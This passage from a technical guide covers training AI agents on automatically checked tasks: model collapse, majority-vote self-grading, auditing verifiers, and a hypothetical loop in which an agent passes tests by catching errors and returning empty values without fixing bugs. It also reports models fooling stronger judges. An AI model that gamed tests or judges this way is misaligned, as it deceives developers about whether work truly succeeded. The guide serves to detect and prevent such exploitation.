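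Zhang and colleagues had more success by combining the two models within each answer. The original model chose each token unless the two models' top choices differed, which happened for about 4% of tokens. In those cases, they used the trained model's choice. The combination kept about 90% of the gain on one attempt and solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, six points more than the trained model. Using the original model for a random 8% of whole answers gave no such benefit. Because the combined method runs both models for every token, the researchers used it to study training and don't recommend it for everyday use.

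For filtered fine-tuning, the arithmetic is a reason to keep several successes per task when they use different approaches, and to add new tasks between rounds. Restarting from the original model also helps preserve solutions that the latest training set lacks.

### Model collapse

The variety of a model's answers can shrink even when every answer kept for training is correct. Model collapse is a decline in quality when each model learns from the unfiltered output of the one before it and errors accumulate.

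Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate replacement text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. Rare patterns tended to disappear first, and later models wrote increasingly poor text. Keeping 10% of the original articles in the training data prevented most of the damage.

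A simple calculation shows why old data helps so much. Suppose each model estimates the average of some quantity from n samples, and the quantity has variance σ². If a model sees only samples from its predecessor, every generation adds a new error with variance σ²/n, so after t generations the total is

t × σ²/n.

Now suppose each generation adds its n samples to all the earlier ones. By generation t, the new samples are only 1/t of the data, so the new error has 1/t² of its former variance. The total is

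(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × σ²/n,

which never exceeds 1.65 σ²/n. After 20 generations, the variance of the error is 20 times σ²/n if the developer replaces the data each time, and 1.6 times σ²/n if the developer keeps it all.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a result of this form for linear regression in 2024 and found the same contrast in experiments with language models. However, the training set grows with every generation.

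Filtering by an outside check can also prevent collapse. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained models on generated data for two tasks, calculating properties of matrices and summarizing news. Performance declined when they used the data unfiltered, but selecting examples with even an imperfect check could prevent this. Filtering also prevented severe damage in *daVinci-Agency*, but the damage without filtering came from a single round, so errors building up over generations didn't cause it.

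Test results bring in outside information every round, so a loop with a good success check is much less exposed to collapse than the original experiments might suggest. But the tests protect only the skills they measure. An agent that trains for many rounds on bug repairs could get worse at explaining its work or at tasks outside programming, and the tests would not show it. Starting each round from the original model and mixing in some of its earlier training data are sensible precautions.

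### When the agent grades itself

When no success check exists, a developer can treat the model's most common answer as correct and reward the attempts that match it. This can work surprisingly well at first. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training, even though only 37% of the majority answers were right.

If attempts are rewarded for matching the most common answer, most of the rewards can be right even when that answer is wrong, because wrong answers often differ from one another. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question. Three give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer and the other 12 each give a different wrong answer. The three matching attempts are wrongly rewarded and the correct attempt wrongly receives nothing, but the other 12 correctly receive nothing, so 75% of the rewards are right.

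In the same study, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on a small set of questions raised its score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

But those few wrong rewards all reinforce the same wrong answer. Training makes that answer more common on this question, so in the next round more attempts match it and fewer give the right one. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. If each question settled on its first majority answer, accuracy could rise no higher than 74% on MATH-500 and 27% on AIME 2024. Learning from one question can change the majority on another, so the real limit may be higher.

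On larger training sets, self-grading has eventually failed. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which training collapsed within about 1,000 steps with every reward based on the model's own output, even with the most stable settings. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, accuracy on the training attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward increased.

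A model can lose the ability to solve some problems before its average score falls. Across three models in one study, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while their success rate on a single attempt stayed level or improved.

Rewarding the model for confidence in its own answers has similar problems. When a fixed copy of the model measured confidence, the model in training learned to exploit this measure after about 100 steps. Measuring confidence with the current model worked for all 150 steps of that experiment but collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

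A small amount of outside checking can make a large difference. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that takes the majority answer to a mathematics question and accepts it only if the proof checker Lean can verify it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the correct answers. In another study, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random.

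Even a poor check can help if it only influences the vote. Researchers gave more weight in the vote to answers that a verification tool accepted, although only 25% to 39% of those answers were right. This beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer that the same tool rejected made the results worse. Methods that tried to stabilize self-grading without outside information delayed collapse but couldn't correct answers that the model consistently got wrong.

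## Auditing a running loop and deciding when to stop

A rising pass rate can mean that the agent is improving, memorizing its training tasks or exploiting the success check. To find out which, the developer needs a few other measurements from every round.

### What to record each round

- The training check's pass rate, both on the training tasks and on a fixed set of unseen tasks.
- The trusted check's score on the same unseen attempts, for one attempt (pass@1) and for several (pass@k).
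- The training check's false positive and false negative rates on the agent's current attempts.
- The cost per kept trajectory, and per kept trajectory that truly succeeded.
- Scores on abilities outside the training tasks, such as explaining code.

Both checks should grade the same attempts at unseen tasks. If the training check grades attempts at training tasks while the trusted check grades attempts at unseen ones, a gap between their scores could come from the tasks or from the checks.

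The last item is easy to skip, but the losses can be large. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment with noisy rewards in which Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

| Pattern | Likely fault | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate rises on training tasks but not on unseen ones | The agent is memorizing tasks | The unseen tasks are of a different kind |
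| Pass rate rises on unseen tasks, but the trusted score stalls or falls | The agent is exploiting the training check | The trusted check rejects a valid new style of solution |
| Pass rate and trusted score both stall | Most tasks are too easy or too hard | The gain is smaller than the noise in the evaluation |
| pass@1 rises and pass@k falls | The agent's solutions are losing variety | The agent makes fewer lucky guesses |
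| pass@1 falls and pass@k holds | Random checking errors have made the agent less consistent | Someone changed the sampling temperature |
| False successes make up more of the kept set | The agent is exploiting the check | New tasks are harder, so true successes are rarer |
| Scores outside the training tasks fall | The training is too narrow | The agent now answers in a format that those tests reject |

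A gap between the two checks is less worrying if it exists from the start and doesn't grow. In the earlier experiment with incomplete Python tests, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that false positives were at their long-run level from the first training steps. The tests overstated the model's ability throughout, but the model didn't learn to exploit them.

The share of false successes also falls as the agent succeeds more often, even if the check stays the same, so the false positive rate is better for comparing rounds.

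Checks with several parts can be misleading in another way. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied a model that had to get a mathematics answer right and also put it in a box. They scored the part that checks for the box by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random success a higher score than a random failure. As the model's success rate rose from 30% to 65%, this AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, barely better than a coin toss. Yet the box checker still recognized unboxed answers almost perfectly. The model had learned to use the box, so 96% of its remaining failures were boxed answers that were wrong, which a box checker can't detect. If q is the share of failures that have the box, even a perfect box checker has an AUC of only

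1 − q/2,

which is 0.52 when q is 96%. A developer who saw the falling AUC and retrained the box checker on current attempts could make it worse, because those attempts contain almost no missing boxes. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each part on the failures it is meant to catch, and keeping old examples of those failures for this purpose.

### How many trajectories to audit

Suppose a developer draws 300 kept trajectories at random, puts them through the trusted check and finds no false successes. If the true share of false successes were π, this would happen with probability (1 − π)^300. Setting that to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula for n cases and no bad ones:

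upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the developer checks 300 kept trajectories and finds no false successes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all kept trajectories are false successes. Finding one would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

| To show with 95% confidence that the share is below | Trajectories to audit, if none is false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
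| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The audit sample has to be random. Picking suspicious trajectories is a good way to find exploits, but not to measure how common they are. Hard tasks also need their own sample, because false successes are most common there.

A low share of false successes among passing attempts doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. Suppose 7,200 of 8,000 attempts at easy tasks pass, and an audit shows that fewer than 1% of those passes are false. There could still be as many as 72 false successes. If the 800 rejected attempts all failed, the check could have passed 72 of 872 failures, a false positive rate of about 8%. At that rate, on hard tasks where only 1% of attempts succeed, about 89% of the kept attempts would be false successes.

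The developer also needs to audit rejected attempts, because any successes the check missed are among them. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients with normal scans usually don't have a biopsy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But at the same rates, there would be about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among all 400 with normal scans, so the scan detects only about 57% of cancers.

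The sample of rejected attempts has to be large as well. In the same example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would change the estimate from 77% to 87%. Suppose an agent makes 8,000 attempts at hard tasks and the check keeps 80, all true successes. Even if a random sample of 300 rejected attempts contains no successes, the full set of 7,920 could still contain 79, so the check may be rejecting almost half of the agent's successes.

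The auditor makes mistakes too, and when false successes are rare, its false alarms can outnumber them. If 1% of kept trajectories are false and the auditor wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, the audit will report about 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this with the formula given earlier for known error rates, using the auditor's error rates instead of the training check's. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) advises estimating those rates on cases drawn the same way as the audit sample, because examples chosen for convenience may be easier or harder to judge.

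An audit of one round is weak evidence about the next, because training changes the attempts the check has to judge. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. An audit before the first round is still useful as a baseline. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes one that needs no training. That audit runs each check on texts of known quality, including some padded with irrelevant evidence, and measures whether the check scores them too high or too low.

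### A loop that stalls in its third round

In this hypothetical example, an agent makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 software repairs in every round, at $1 per attempt. The training check is each project's tests, and the trusted check is a careful review at $5 per attempt. In each round, the developer reviews 300 kept attempts, 300 rejected ones and four attempts at each of 200 unseen tasks. These 1,400 reviews cost $7,000, nearly as much as the $8,000 spent on training attempts. Each column describes the agent that made that round's attempts, so round 1 is the original agent.

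| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, training tasks | 24% | 36% | 48% |
| Pass rate, unseen tasks | 22% | 33% | 46% |
| Trusted pass@1, unseen tasks | 21% | 27% | 27% |
| Trusted pass@4, unseen tasks | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| False successes in 300 kept attempts | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| True successes in 300 rejected attempts | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Estimated false positive rate | 3% | 10% | 27% |
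| Estimated false negative rate | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Cost per kept trajectory | $4.17 | $2.78 | $2.08 |
| Cost per kept true success | $4.63 | $3.47 | $3.47 |
| Score on unrelated tasks | 61% | 60% | 61% |

Scaling up both samples gives the error rates. In round 3, the tests passed 3,840 attempts, and 40% of the sampled passes were false, which implies 1,536 false successes. Of the 4,160 rejected attempts, 2%, or about 83, were true successes, leaving 4,077 actual failures. The false positive rate is therefore 1,536 / (1,536 + 4,077), or 27%.

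Judging by the pass rate and the cost per kept trajectory, round 3 was the best so far. But the share of attempts that pass and truly succeed is

pass rate × (1 − share of false successes),

which is 0.36 × 0.8 = 28.8% in round 2 and 0.48 × 0.6 = 28.8% in round 3. All of the increase in the pass rate came from false successes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses the same product to show when a rising pass rate hides a fall in true success. It happens when the false share grows fast enough to outweigh the extra passes.

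Memorization is an unlikely cause, because the pass rate rose almost as much on unseen tasks. Chance can't explain the increase in the share of false successes, since its 95% interval was 16% to 25% in round 2 and 35% to 46% in round 3. But chance could move the trusted score by three or four points, so the agent may have improved or declined slightly.

The tests might have changed, for example after a software update. To check, the developer reruns the current tests on the stored attempts from round 1, and 24% pass, as before. If the false positive rate had still been 3%, the false share in round 3 would have been only about 7%. So the agent's failures have changed, rather than the tests.

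In 6, 33 and then 90 of the false successes found in the three audits, the agent's code caught the error and returned an empty value, which stopped the crash without fixing the bug. The other false successes numbered 24, 27 and 30. Nearly all the growth in false successes therefore comes from this pattern, which appears in many projects, so removing a few bad tasks wouldn't solve the problem.

The developer should therefore repair the check before paying for more attempts. The new tests should accept the reference fixes and reject the 129 patches that returned an empty value. Running them on the 690 true successes found in the audits will show how many correct patches they reject. The developer can then recheck the stored attempts from rounds 1 and 2 and retrain the original model on those that still pass. Other remedies might also work, but this one needs no new attempts and avoids starting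 from an agent that has already learned to exploit the check.

If the trusted score now rises above 27%, the loop can continue. If it doesn't, the next step is to examine the tasks. If most true successes come from tasks the agent nearly always solves, and most other tasks have none, adding new tasks of intermediate difficulty is a better use of the budget than running another round on the old ones.

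It is probably time to stop if the trusted score doesn't move for two rounds even though the check is sound and the agent still has plenty of suitable tasks. By the earlier break-even calculation, a round that cost $16,000, including audits and training, and raised success from 27% to 30% would need about 43,000 solved tasks to repay its cost.

The developer should keep the version with the best trusted score, then measure it again on tasks not used in any decision, because choosing the best of several rounds favors lucky scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a measure used to decide when to stop training also comes under optimization pressure, so it gradually becomes less trustworthy.

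### What to report

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol for training with automatic checks, because studies rarely describe the check well enough for others to reproduce its errors.

| Subject | What to report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The check | Its version and settings, how it extracts answers, how much it covers, and the separate grader used for evaluation | Settings alone can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts |
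| Its errors | Both error rates, or Youden's index with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training; the pattern of errors; attempts to fool model judges; the rate of invalid responses | Errors change as the model does, and the same rate can cause a delay or a collapse |
| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; the final and best versions; pass@k with pass@1; variation between runs | The training reward can rise while true success falls, and the best version can hide a later collapse |
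| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model, with a test for leaked questions; results by problem and category | Some models improve even with meaningless rewards, and averages can hide lost abilities |
| Self-grading | How often the rewards are right, as well as the majority answers | The two can differ widely |
| Data | Audited reference answers, distillation data filtered for true success, and published verdicts and code | Wrong answers and a few cheating examples can do lasting damage |

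According to the protocol, randomness in a model's word choices should also not be taken as a sign of healthy training, and the ProRL results support this.

Gupta and Joshi describe a case that shows why the comparison with random rewards is worth making. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already seen the questions in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Testing another model family is especially important because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

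The protocol is a good minimum for published research, but it doesn't specify how large audits should be or when to stop the loop. A developer running a loop also needs to know the costs and the share of false successes in each set of attempts kept for training.

### When the trusted check is costly or wrong

It is hard to find a check that can be trusted on long agent tasks. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 attempts by leading models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an auditing agent looked for requirements that the code might violate and wrote tests for them, keeping only tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent rejected tests that asked for more than the task did. Overall, 34.4% of the passing attempts violated a requirement. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a set of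 very long tasks.

On the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues compared costs, this audit cost about $9 per passing attempt. A cheaper version audited a few attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. It caught 72.4% of the bad attempts that the full audit caught, for 15.4% of the cost, but only about half of the attempts it rejected were also rejected by the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

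Auditors can also disagree widely about how many passing attempts are wrong. On DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344, or 0.9%. The two audits covered different models and attempts, and Rajan required several model reviewers to agree, so 0.9% is a minimum. Even so, a developer's view of the check could depend heavily on which audit they read. Stricter tests alone don't resolve the disagreement, because they can reject correct programs. Of the 2,821 programs that passed Zhang's original tests but failed the larger set, only about 48% were truly wrong.

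Some agent data can be audited cheaply. Rajan's audit of NVIDIA's software repairs, which used only models as reviewers, cost $2.51 for 384 kept attempts. It found nine wrong fixes, which puts the share of wrong fixes among kept attempts between 1.2% and 4.4% with 95% confidence. Repairing the checks takes much more work. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan could still pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks without solving them.

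The problem may get worse as tasks get longer. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how far coding agents' scores on validation tests exceeded their scores on held-out tests. For programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning an agent passed all the validation tests and none of the held-out ones. Larger programs have many more interactions between features, which tests of single features miss.

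If a person needs two hours to review one such program, auditing 300 takes 600 hours. A team that has time for only 30 reviews and finds nothing wrong can rule out a false share above about 10%, but not one of 5%.

An agent can also learn to fool the trusted check without training on it. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were trained against one judge and produced writing that also fooled the stronger judge used as the standard. A trusted check that is consistently too strict or too lenient can still show whether one round beat the last, but not if the agent's attempts increasingly contain faults the check misses. For long tasks, human reviewers can probably learn most from attempts where two independent audits disagree, plus a small random sample of those where they agree, in case both audits miss the same fault.
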